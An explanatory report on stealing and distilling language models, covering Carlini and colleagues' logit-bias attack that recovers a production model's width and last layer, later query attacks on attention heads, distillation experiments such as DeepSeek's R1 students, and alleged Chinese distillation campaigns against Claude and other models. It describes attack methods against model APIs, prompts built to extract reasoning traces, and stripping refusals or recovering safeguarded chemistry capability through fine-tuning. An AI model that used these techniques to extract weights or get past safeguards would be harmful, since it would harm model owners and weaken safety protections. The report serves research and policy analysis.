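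Carlini and colleagues therefore started from the output. The final step in a language model multiplies the hidden state, a list of $h$ numbers, by a matrix $W$ to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The model's width, $h$, is much smaller than the size of the vocabulary. For example, if a model's hidden state has two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and its vocabulary has three tokens with logits $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, the third logit is the sum of the other two for every prompt. A customer who collected the logits for several prompts would find that only two of the three vary independently, and would conclude that the width is two.

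The attacker sends $n$ random prompts and makes the returned logits the columns of a matrix $Q$. Since $Q=WH$, where the columns of $H$ are the hidden states, the rank of $Q$ (the number of independent directions in it) cannot exceed the model's hidden width $h$. Once $n$ is larger than $h$, the rank normally equals $h$. Rounding errors slightly obscure the rank, so Carlini and colleagues calculated the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it varies in each direction, and looked for a sudden drop. On five of six open models, the drop came within one of the true width. On the sixth, a small GPT-2 model, the attack gave a width of 757 instead of the documented 768, and they found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

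The same calculation yields $WG$, the last layer $W$ multiplied by an unknown $h \times h$ matrix $G$. The logits alone cannot determine $G$, because replacing $W$ with $WG$ and undoing $G$ in the hidden state would leave every logit unchanged. For a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, $G$ accounts for about 17 million of the layer's 410 million numbers.

No production API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. But OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and let customers add a "logit bias", a number that raises or lowers a chosen token's logit. They added a large bias $B$ to an unlikely token $i$, which pushed it into the top five, and compared it with a reference token $R$. The softmax subtracts the same quantity from every log-probability, so the quantity cancels in the difference:

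$$z_i-z_R=y_i-y_R-B$$

where $z$ stands for the original logits and $y$ for the log-probabilities returned. Each query reveals four logits this way, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries per prompt in the method's simplest form.

OpenAI gave permission to test this on five of its models as they stood on 1 January 2024, and confirmed that the recovered widths were correct.

| Model | Width recovered | Cost of finding the width (dollars) | Cost of the last layer (dollars) |
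|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 1 | 4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 2 | 12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 2 | 12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | 200 | 2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | 800 | 8,000 (estimate) |

In "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model", researchers extracted the final layer only from OpenAI's ada and babbage models, and deleted the data afterwards. For the other three models, they only estimated the cost of extracting the layer, to protect the weights.

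These prices are for a version of the interface that has since changed. OpenAI had already blocked a cheaper attack in 2023, when it stopped returning log-probabilities for the tokens in a customer's own prompt. After Carlini and colleagues reported their attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. One remedy the researchers suggested was to forbid logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times more expensive. The attack still works, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias required shows how far its logit was below the top one. Replacing adjustable biases with a list of forbidden tokens would stop the attack but also prevent some legitimate uses.

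Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer. Its width gives some indication of the model's size, which companies often keep secret, but the layer cannot generate text without the rest of the model.

### Inner layers since 2024

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they saw no obvious way to recover more than the last layer, since everything before it is non-linear. Nobody appears to have published a method that does so on a production model, but researchers have made progress on recovering individual components of a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models.

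*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) considers a single attention head on its own. The attacker can input any vectors and receives a single number as output. If the input is one vector, the head has nothing else to attend to, so the output directly reveals one set of weights. With two vectors, attention reduces to the logistic function in Tramèr and colleagues' attack, and the attacker can reverse it in the same way. The number of queries grows with the square of the width.

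Real transformer layers run many heads in parallel, and an observer sees only their combined output. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that different sets of weights can then produce identical outputs, so in general no number of queries can tell them apart. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, recover everything that queries can distinguish, by merging heads that always behave alike. They send one vector followed by $m$ copies of another, and vary $m$. As $m$ grows, the first vector's influence fades at a different rate in each head, which lets them separate the heads. For $H$ heads and width $d$, the method uses $4Hd^2-2H+1$ queries. With 32 heads and a width of 4,096, that is about 2.1 billion queries for part of one layer, or roughly four per recovered weight.

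Transformers also contain feed-forward blocks, which often use smooth functions without creases. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) instead uses the curvature of the output to find the directions of a block's hidden weights, then fits the remaining parameters with more queries.

All three attacks assume that the attacker can choose the vectors entering the component and read its raw output. An API customer can send only tokens, which the model converts into vectors from a fixed set, and sees the component's output only after dozens of further layers have changed it. Kim and Kim's proof also assumes exact outputs. They show that small errors need not prevent recovery, but that no single limit on the errors' effect holds for all models. The new methods help with attention and smooth functions, two of the obstacles Carlini and colleagues listed, but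 not with tokens, size or rounding.

Queries become much more useful to someone who already holds most of the weights. A thief who has most of a weight file may be able to train a substitute for the missing part, depending on which part it is. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, tested a scheme in which a company installs a model on a customer's own computers and locks only the last layer inside secure hardware. They used Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, in place of a secret one. An attacker who had the other layers trained a replacement for the hidden one on the model's replies. The rebuilt model reached 98 to 99 percent of the original's score on tests of common-sense reasoning, but only about 40 percent on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Hiding a few of the first layers instead protected the model about as well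 as hiding all of it.

### How much of the model is left

In a model with a width of 4,096, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 70 billion parameters, the kind of layer that Carlini and colleagues recovered would have $4{,}096\times100{,}000$, or about 410 million, weights. That is 0.6 percent of the model's parameters.

A counting argument sets a minimum for the whole. Suppose a model has a trillion weights stored in 8 bits each, so that the file holds 8 trillion bits. A token drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey at most $\log_2 100{,}000\approx16.6$ bits. If the file could contain any combination of bits, the attacker would need at least

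$$\frac{8\times10^{12}}{16.6}\approx4.8\times10^{11}$$

tokens, or about 480 billion, to tell the right file from all the others. The minimum holds however cleverly the attacker chooses the prompts, because there would otherwise be fewer possible sets of replies than possible files. It is 48 times as many tokens as Lambert's figure for a large reasoning training set. One account collecting 100 tokens per second would need about 150 years.

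The true requirement is certainly much higher. A token conveys 16.6 bits only if all 100,000 tokens are equally likely, and language models are usually far more predictable. In the earlier example of Australia's capital, a token drawn from the teacher's probabilities conveys about 1.1 bits. At that rate the minimum rises to more than 7 trillion tokens, and some of that information is only the randomness of the draw. The minimum also gives no method for computing the weights from the replies. A similar count for Liu and colleagues' 25,000-parameter network gives about 2,500 replies, since each reply contained ten 64-bit numbers, but their attack needed roughly 370,000 times as many. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on logistic regression, by contrast, used almost exactly as many replies as there were unknowns.

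The minimum would be lower if the weights were stored at lower precision or the API returned more than text. Carlini and colleagues note that companies typically store large models at 4 or 8 bits per weight, and storing them at 4 bits would halve the minimum. An API that returned every logit would reduce it far more. For a model with a width of 4,096, each token would come with about 4,096 independent numbers, or some 65,000 bits at 16-bit precision. The minimum would fall to about 120 million tokens, which one account at 100 tokens per second could collect in two weeks. This may explain why RAND estimated that an attacker at that speed would need only months, which is too short for extracting a trillion weights through a text-only API.

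The minimum number of tokens needed for extraction would not by itself protect a text-only model from a wealthy attacker. At an illustrative price of 10 dollars per million tokens, 480 billion tokens cost 4.8 million dollars, much less than training a frontier model. The obstacle is that nobody has published a way to turn the text into weights. Nevo fairly cautions that successful extractors would have little reason to publish, but a secret method would need at least as many tokens, and a provider could notice hundreds of billions of tokens going to one group of accounts.

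The count applies only to recovering the weights themselves. Training a student model to imitate the original's behaviour can take far fewer tokens. In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose adding noise to the scores that some APIs still return. They say the minimum number of queries needed for imitation remains an open problem.

Published attacks can recover the width of a production model and a transformed copy of its last layer if the API exposes log-probabilities or lets users adjust token biases. They do not recover the rest of the weights, so they do not allow a rival to do anything that requires the original file. Anyone who argues that selling access to a model makes securing its weights pointless therefore has to rely on imitation, in which a rival trains its own model on the original's outputs.

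## Experiments on how much capability passes through a model's outputs

In distillation experiments, researchers fine-tune a student model on a teacher model's replies and give both models the same test. The student's score as a share of the teacher's is a rough guide to $f$, the fraction of a stolen model's value that a distilled copy would have, because a model that scores 90 percent as well is not necessarily worth 90 percent as much. In the experiments below, the share ranges from about 25 percent to 97 percent. It depends on the size of the student, how much of the teacher's reasoning its replies include, and whether the test measures reasoning methods or factual knowledge.

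### Imitating ChatGPT's answers

Early in 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and many concluded that their models had nearly caught up with it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

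About 70 crowd workers compared the student models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and judged roughly 70 percent of the students' answers to be at least as good. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and academic subjects, the students did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse, however much data they were trained on. They had learned ChatGPT's style. For example, when ChatGPT answered with a list, the model without this training did the same 13 percent of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81 percent of the time. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily mistake a fluent, confident answer for a correct one.

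The students' text also became less toxic as the training data grew, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. A distilled model can therefore keep some of the owner's safeguards, though a distiller who doesn't want them can delete the refusals from the training data.

Imitation worked better when it was limited to a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and trained some student models on those alone.

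| Student | Score on Natural Questions before training | After broad conversations | After 6,000 similar questions | ChatGPT's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |

These figures allow a second measure, the part of the gap between student and teacher that the training closed:

$$g=\frac{s_{\text{after}}-s_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{teacher}}-s_{\text{before}}}$$

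For the larger student, the narrow examples closed $(27-20)/(31-20)$, or 64 percent, of the gap, while the broad conversations widened it. The student probably learned few of the facts in the test from 6,000 examples. Gudibande and colleagues favour the view that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to draw on knowledge it already has from pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, which uses a vast amount of general text. They concluded that broad imitation would need either an unwieldy amount of data or a stronger base model. They also thought that a group could easily copy the manner and behaviour of another group's model if their base models were equally good.

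### What reasoning traces changed

Student models in 2023 learned mainly from finished answers. Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, write out thousands of tokens of working, which gives student models much more to learn from.

Suppose that a student gives the right answer to a problem a probability of only 2 percent if it has to name it at once, but gives each of four short steps towards it a probability of 95 percent. If it writes out the steps, it succeeds with probability $0.95^4$, or about 81 percent. Fine-tuning on bare answers trains the difficult jump, whereas fine-tuning on traces trains the easy steps and the habit of writing them down. The same arithmetic suggests where small students will fail. Over thirty steps, a model that gets each one right 99 percent of the time solves 74 percent of problems, and a model that gets each one right 95 percent of the time solves 21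 percent. (The numbers are invented, and real traces also contain checks and corrections, which soften the effect.)

The best-documented test is the one behind Clark's warning, in which DeepSeek trained open-weight models on 800,000 samples from its reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek-AI (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that these student models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and Meta's Llama family, and that the two smallest Qwen models already specialised in mathematics. DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning, with two or three passes through the data. At the roughly 5,000 tokens per sample that Epoch AI assumes, the data set contained about 4 billion tokens, some 27 times as many as the largest data set of 2023.

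The tests were AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest for American school students; MATH-500, a set of generally easier competition problems; GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level; and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The percentages in brackets are each student model's score as a share of R1's.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
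|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 (91%) | 94.3 (97%) | 62.1 (87%) | 57.2 (87%) |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 (87%) | 93.9 (97%) | 59.1 (83%) | 53.1 (81%) |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 (70%) | 92.8 (95%) | 49.1 (69%) | 37.6 (57%) |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 (36%) | 83.9 (86%) | 33.8 (47%) | 16.9 (26%) |

On these tests, the largest Qwen student scored about 90 percent as high as its teacher. A Llama student with 70 billion parameters did no better overall, scoring 88 percent as high as its teacher on AIME and 91 percent as high on GPQA.

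Some of these shares overstate how much capability the student keeps. A student that keeps 97 percent of R1's score on MATH-500 still fails about twice as many problems, 5.7 percent against R1's 2.7 percent. GPQA questions have four choices, so guessing earns 25 percent on average. Of R1's score above that level, the 32-billion-parameter student keeps 80 percent and the 1.5-billion-parameter student keeps 19 percent.

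R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, so the 32-billion-parameter student does nearly as much calculation per token as R1. The 14-billion student does well under half as much as R1, so it is better evidence that a smaller model can keep most of R1's performance on these tests. The 7-billion student does about a fifth as much and falls well behind on everything but MATH-500.

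AIME scores are noisy because each year's contest has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the score by 3.3 points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports 25 runs of the 14-billion-parameter student on AIME 2024. Scores ranged from 56.7 to 80.0, and the student's best runs matched R1's average. The student's average was 70.0, almost exactly DeepSeek's figure. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found averages of 52.3 for the 7-billion-parameter student and 28.7 for the 1.5-billion-parameter student, also close to DeepSeek's figures.

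The same two students did worse on the 2025 contest, which took place after DeepSeek released them. They scored 39.0 and 22.3 percent, while R1 fell only to about 75 percent in DeepSeek-AI's own test. The 7-billion-parameter student's score therefore dropped from 66 to 52 percent of its teacher's. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek seems to have used only one of that year's two exam papers, but it suggests that scores on older contests overstate what the small students learned. DeepSeek removed test questions from its training data by searching for matching strings of words, and acknowledges that this method can't catch paraphrases.

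These shares don't measure how much the students gained from R1, since the Qwen models could already do some mathematics. For comparison, DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model without any samples from R1, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 | R1 | Part of the gap that distillation closed |
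|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 78% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 43% |

R1's samples helped most on contest mathematics and least on GPQA, probably because GPQA depends more on scientific knowledge and less on long chains of deduction.

This result weakens one premise of the catch-up argument, that a rival has to pay for its own reinforcement learning. A mid-sized model gained more from training on R1's outputs than from a long run of reinforcement learning on its own attempts. In DeepSeek's early trials, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning alone, because they began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Distillation still depended on R1 having been trained, and DeepSeek concludes that further progress may still require larger base models and more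 reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the students after distillation, a step most rivals would take and one it expected could raise their scores substantially. The table may therefore understate what a determined distiller would get.

### Full traces, summaries and bare answers

DeepSeek trained its students on R1's full reasoning, but customers of most closed models cannot see the full reasoning. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested what a student learns from summaries of a model's reasoning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on roughly 5,000 school word problems from GSM8K and, in separate runs, on 5,000 competition problems from MATH. Three commercial models supplied answers with summaries of their reasoning. In another experiment with the same student, the teacher was an open seven-billion-parameter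 model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and it supplied its full traces. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Summaries from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| Summaries from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |
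| Full traces from the open 7-billion model | about 57 | about 15 |

On the school problems, nearly all of the improvement came from showing the student some working. On the competition problems, training on bare answers raised the student's score from 1 percent to 11 percent, and summaries added another one to five points. Full traces from a modest open model worked about as well as summaries from much stronger models. Perhaps a summary contains most of what such a small student can learn, or perhaps the teachers' greater strength made up for the missing detail. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because both the teachers and the format varied.

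A starting score of 0.76 percent is about ten correct answers out of 1,319 on problems meant for schoolchildren, which is probably too low to reflect the model's arithmetic ability. A model fresh from pre-training continues text and has had little practice answering questions, and Gudibande and colleagues noticed that their untrained students often failed to follow instructions at all. Formatting can't be the whole explanation, because training on final answers also teaches a model to give an answer, and it yielded a score of only 3.43 percent. The student seems to have gained mostly the habit of working in steps, which it learned as well from a modest open model as from the commercial models. The rise to 55 percent is therefore weak evidence of how much of a frontier model's special ability passes through its summaries.

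The low scores on MATH aren't an upper limit on transfer either. DeepSeek's smallest student, with half as many parameters, scored 83.9 percent on MATH-500, though it started from a model already specialised in mathematics and was trained on 160 times as many samples.

Replacing reasoning traces with summaries may also give providers less protection than they expect. According to Allouah and colleagues, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained a separate model in 2026 to reconstruct detailed reasoning from a summary and an answer, then fine-tuned student models on the reconstructions.

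Distillation may even reduce the ability of a student model that can already reason. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated an earlier study but also tested the students before training. The students were six Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. They were trained on teacher models' worked solutions to MATH problems, and in most cases did worse on five mathematics tests than before. The researchers leave the cause open. The students may have forgotten some of what they knew, or the teachers' solutions may have been poorer than the material Alibaba had used.

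Kajitsuka and colleagues then picked 15 puzzle-like tasks on which the teachers led the students by more than 30 points, and distillation usually helped on these. When two teachers differed a lot in ability, the better one's students did at least as well as the weaker one's, even when the students were small. This was mainly because the better teacher solved more problems and so supplied more examples, and much less because its reasoning was easier to learn from. These results fit Lambert's description of the benefits as "jagged", though most come from single runs on small test sets.

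### The saving in computing power

Epoch AI estimates that distillation lets a rival lab use several times less computing power to reach about 95 percent of a stronger model's performance over a broad range of tests. The estimate rests on three comparisons.

The first comparison uses DeepSeek's distilled student models. Matching their GPQA scores without distillation would take several times as much pre-training compute, and matching their MATH scores would take hundreds of times as much or more. Epoch AI distrusts these estimates because they differ so widely between the two tests. The second comparison is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound. The third is OpenAI's "mini" models, which the company distills from larger ones. Based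 on their speed, the mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

The three comparisons measure different things (computing, tokens and parameters), and nobody has a reliable way to convert one into another. The voting figure also relies on people's preferences, which were misleading in 2023, when crowd workers liked the imitators' answers but tests showed no gain. Epoch AI notes that the mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks.

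The DeepSeek result is in one respect stronger than Epoch AI suggests. Epoch AI says the students had access to R1's token probabilities, which customers of a closed model don't get, but DeepSeek-AI describes only fine-tuning on generated samples. The best students therefore kept nine tenths of R1's performance by training on text alone, though that text included full reasoning traces.

One of Epoch AI's caveats to the estimate is that abilities become harder to transfer as the student shrinks. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. This matters much more to someone who wants a cheap copy than to a lab that can train a student as large as the teacher.

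A second caveat is that developers may tune distilled models towards particular benchmarks, which can make them do worse in general use. The 7-billion-parameter student's drop on the 2025 AIME contest fits this, though one result can't establish it.

The third is weak recall of facts. A thief who copied the weights would get all the facts stored in them, but a teacher's text contains only some of those facts, and a proof in algebra contains very few. Models trained to imitate ChatGPT scored lower on Natural Questions after training on general conversations. Huang and colleagues' rebuilt Llama 2 also did far worse on that test than on common sense. DeepSeek reported its students' results only on mathematics, science and programming, so its table may leave out the area where distillation does worst.

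Epoch AI's estimate covers a broad range of abilities. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) studied a single dangerous ability, in chemistry. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, they found that open models trained on a frontier model's answers recovered about 40 percent of a capability gap.

### Students close to the frontier

None of these experiments tests a student that is already nearly as good as its teacher, which is the case that matters most for competition between leading labs. No student had more than 72 billion parameters, and the commercial teachers in *The Distillation Game* included two of the smaller, cheaper models that companies sell beside their best ones. Most of the tests use fairly short questions whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek reports R1's score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real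 software, but gives no scores for the students. These results don't show whether distillation passes on the ability to carry out a long task with tools, which is now much of what customers pay for.

In DeepSeek's table, larger students keep more of the teacher's score, so a student of the teacher's own size might keep nearly all of it. In Kajitsuka and colleagues' tests, students that started out strong often gained nothing. These results can both hold because the share kept includes what the student could already score before distillation. For a rival lab with a near-frontier model, that share greatly overstates the effect of distillation. Suppose such a model scores 90 where its teacher scores 100, and distillation lifts it to 93. It now has 93 percent of the teacher's score, but distillation has closed only 30 percent of the gap.

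In a clean test, researchers would train one copy of a near-frontier model on a stronger model's outputs, use the same computing power to train a second copy without them, and compare the two on new problems. Only a large lab could afford this, and none appears to have published such a test. The available evidence about near-frontier student models comes from models already in use, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Outsiders can test these models but cannot see what went into their training.

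## The distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026 and the models they are said to have fed

Most of what the public knows about one company distilling another's models comes from accusations. Model owners have counted suspicious queries, American agencies have named companies, and reporters have collected Chinese papers that openly describe the practice. Chinese developers very likely gathered American models' answers in large quantities, but it is much harder to tell how much those answers improved their own models.

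### What the model owners reported

Shortly after DeepSeek's app became the top free iPhone app in early 2025, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs while training the next generation of R1, and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences (Bloomberg's account in Taipei Times, 2026). Two months later, Yusuf Mahmood said in written testimony to the same committee that Google, Anthropic and xAI had also accused Chinese companies.

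In its February post, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. On 10 June it said in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had run a larger campaign. According to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the letter put that campaign at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

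| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the queries sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers; inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents; coding; data analysis; operating a computer; vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents; tool use and the coordination of tools |
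| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents; software engineering; long tasks |

Anthropic says it identified the first three companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. In Moonshot's case, the request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

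Some of the queries make little sense as ordinary use. Prompts from DeepSeek's accounts gave Claude a finished response and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write it out step by step. This produces text of the same kind as Claude's hidden reasoning trace, though not the trace itself, and a student model can train on it. Other prompts asked for acceptable ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these answers to teach its own models to steer away from censored subjects. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, though Anthropic doesn't say how well this worked.

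### How far the counts can be trusted

No independent party has audited these numbers. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by SCSP, an American think tank that favours a firm response to China, collects Anthropic's figures and labels them as provider-reported allegations. It also notes that the figures are lower bounds and cover different periods. The logs belong to Anthropic, so outsiders cannot repeat the attribution.

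Anthropic's counts could be too low, since they include only the traffic it caught. They could be too high, because not every query from an accused company or through a suspicious account was meant for training. Anthropic says resellers mix distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, but it doesn't explain how it separated the two. The American agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for its own software work. Using an assistant to write software produces traffic similar to collecting programming examples for training, and programming was MiniMax's main target.

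Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges were spread over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, or about 26 per account per day. A software developer using an AI agent to edit code could easily exceed that. Almost all the evidence for a campaign is therefore in the links between accounts, which only the provider can see.

Even an exact count of exchanges would be a poor measure of training data. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* puts a typical data set for supervised fine-tuning at around a million prompts with good answers. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a small part of one. Lambert thinks DeepSeek probably used Claude for grading to start off an internal model or run a small experiment. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would fill several data sets if each exchange were a separate problem with a full answer. But a coding agent calls the model again after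 every step. If a task took fifty calls (an invented figure), 13 million exchanges would cover only 260,000 tasks.

Anthropic's count for DeepSeek is about a two-hundredth of its count for Alibaba, even though DeepSeek's success did most to make distillation a political issue. DeepSeek may have taken far more from other companies' models, which Anthropic's figures would not include.

### The joint advisory and its dates

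The US government's main public statement on the campaigns is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say the companies reached the models through official APIs, cloud providers and a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations".

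For each company, the agencies list the models it queried and the skills it wanted. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports, for example, that Z.AI had by mid-2026 distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop step-by-step reasoning. The lists are more specific than anything the government had published before, but they come without logs or samples that an outsider could check, so their internal consistency matters more than usual.

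The agencies' list for DeepSeek is inconsistent as written. They say that DeepSeek distilled twelve models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but it released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed. Three of them, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give.

DeepSeek did keep updating both models, and the updates resolve part of the problem.

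| DeepSeek release | Date | Models on the agencies' list that had come out since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o (both already available) |
| R1 | January 2025 | None |
| V3, updated | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1, updated | May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

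The list also contains "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", but OpenAI never sold models under those names. The agencies probably meant GPT-4o mini, from 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

If "V3" covers everything up to V3.2, every model on the list could have contributed to some version of V3, though several of the intervals are very short. Claude Sonnet 4 came out six days before the updated R1, and GPT-5 two weeks before V3.1. The claim about R1 is still wrong if "R1" covers its updated version, because DeepSeek moved its reasoning into the V3 line after May 2025, before GPT-5 came out. The stated period is wrong either way, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not been released by the middle of 2025.

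The agencies say MiniMax distilled Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model in late 2025. But MiniMax released M2 in October, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. MiniMax released an updated M2 in December, so here too the agencies seem to have used one name for a series of releases.

The most likely explanation for the advisory's errors is careless drafting, in which someone copied model names from records of several periods under one heading. The errors don't show that the underlying intelligence is false. The advisory is marked version 1.0, and no corrected version appears to have followed.

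The dates matter most for the original R1, which persuaded many people that a Chinese lab could match American reasoning models cheaply. Of the twelve models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o had certainly come out when R1 was released, and neither is a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, which people suspected DeepSeek of copying, isn't on the list. DeepSeek may still have used GPT-4o's answers to train the original V3, on which it built R1. But the agencies' list doesn't support the claim that DeepSeek took R1's reasoning from an American reasoning model. The agencies also complain that DeepSeek's reported training cost of 5.6 million dollars omits the cost of distilled data. How much that omission matters depends on how much data DeepSeek collected.

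The agencies' broadest claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work, does not follow from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which the agencies cite as evidence. A company may collect billions of tokens because they are cheap and still get most of its progress from something else.

### Chinese papers and Chinese denials

Distillation is better documented where developers have described it in their own publications. In November 2026 Reuters reported on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, in an article that The Straits Times ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in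 two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025 Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models. In a 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans to train a small model to coordinate other AI agents.

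These records show that Chinese researchers openly used American models as teachers, at least until the subject became politically sensitive. The evidence doesn't depend on the word of a rival company or a foreign government, but the projects are small. A set of 10,750 examples is about a hundredth of the size Lambert gives for a fine-tuning data set, and an academic project like this is poor evidence of what Moonshot or MiniMax did with millions of exchanges.

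Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. A US official said Washington believes that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation was attractive because it allowed repeated use of one expensive query.

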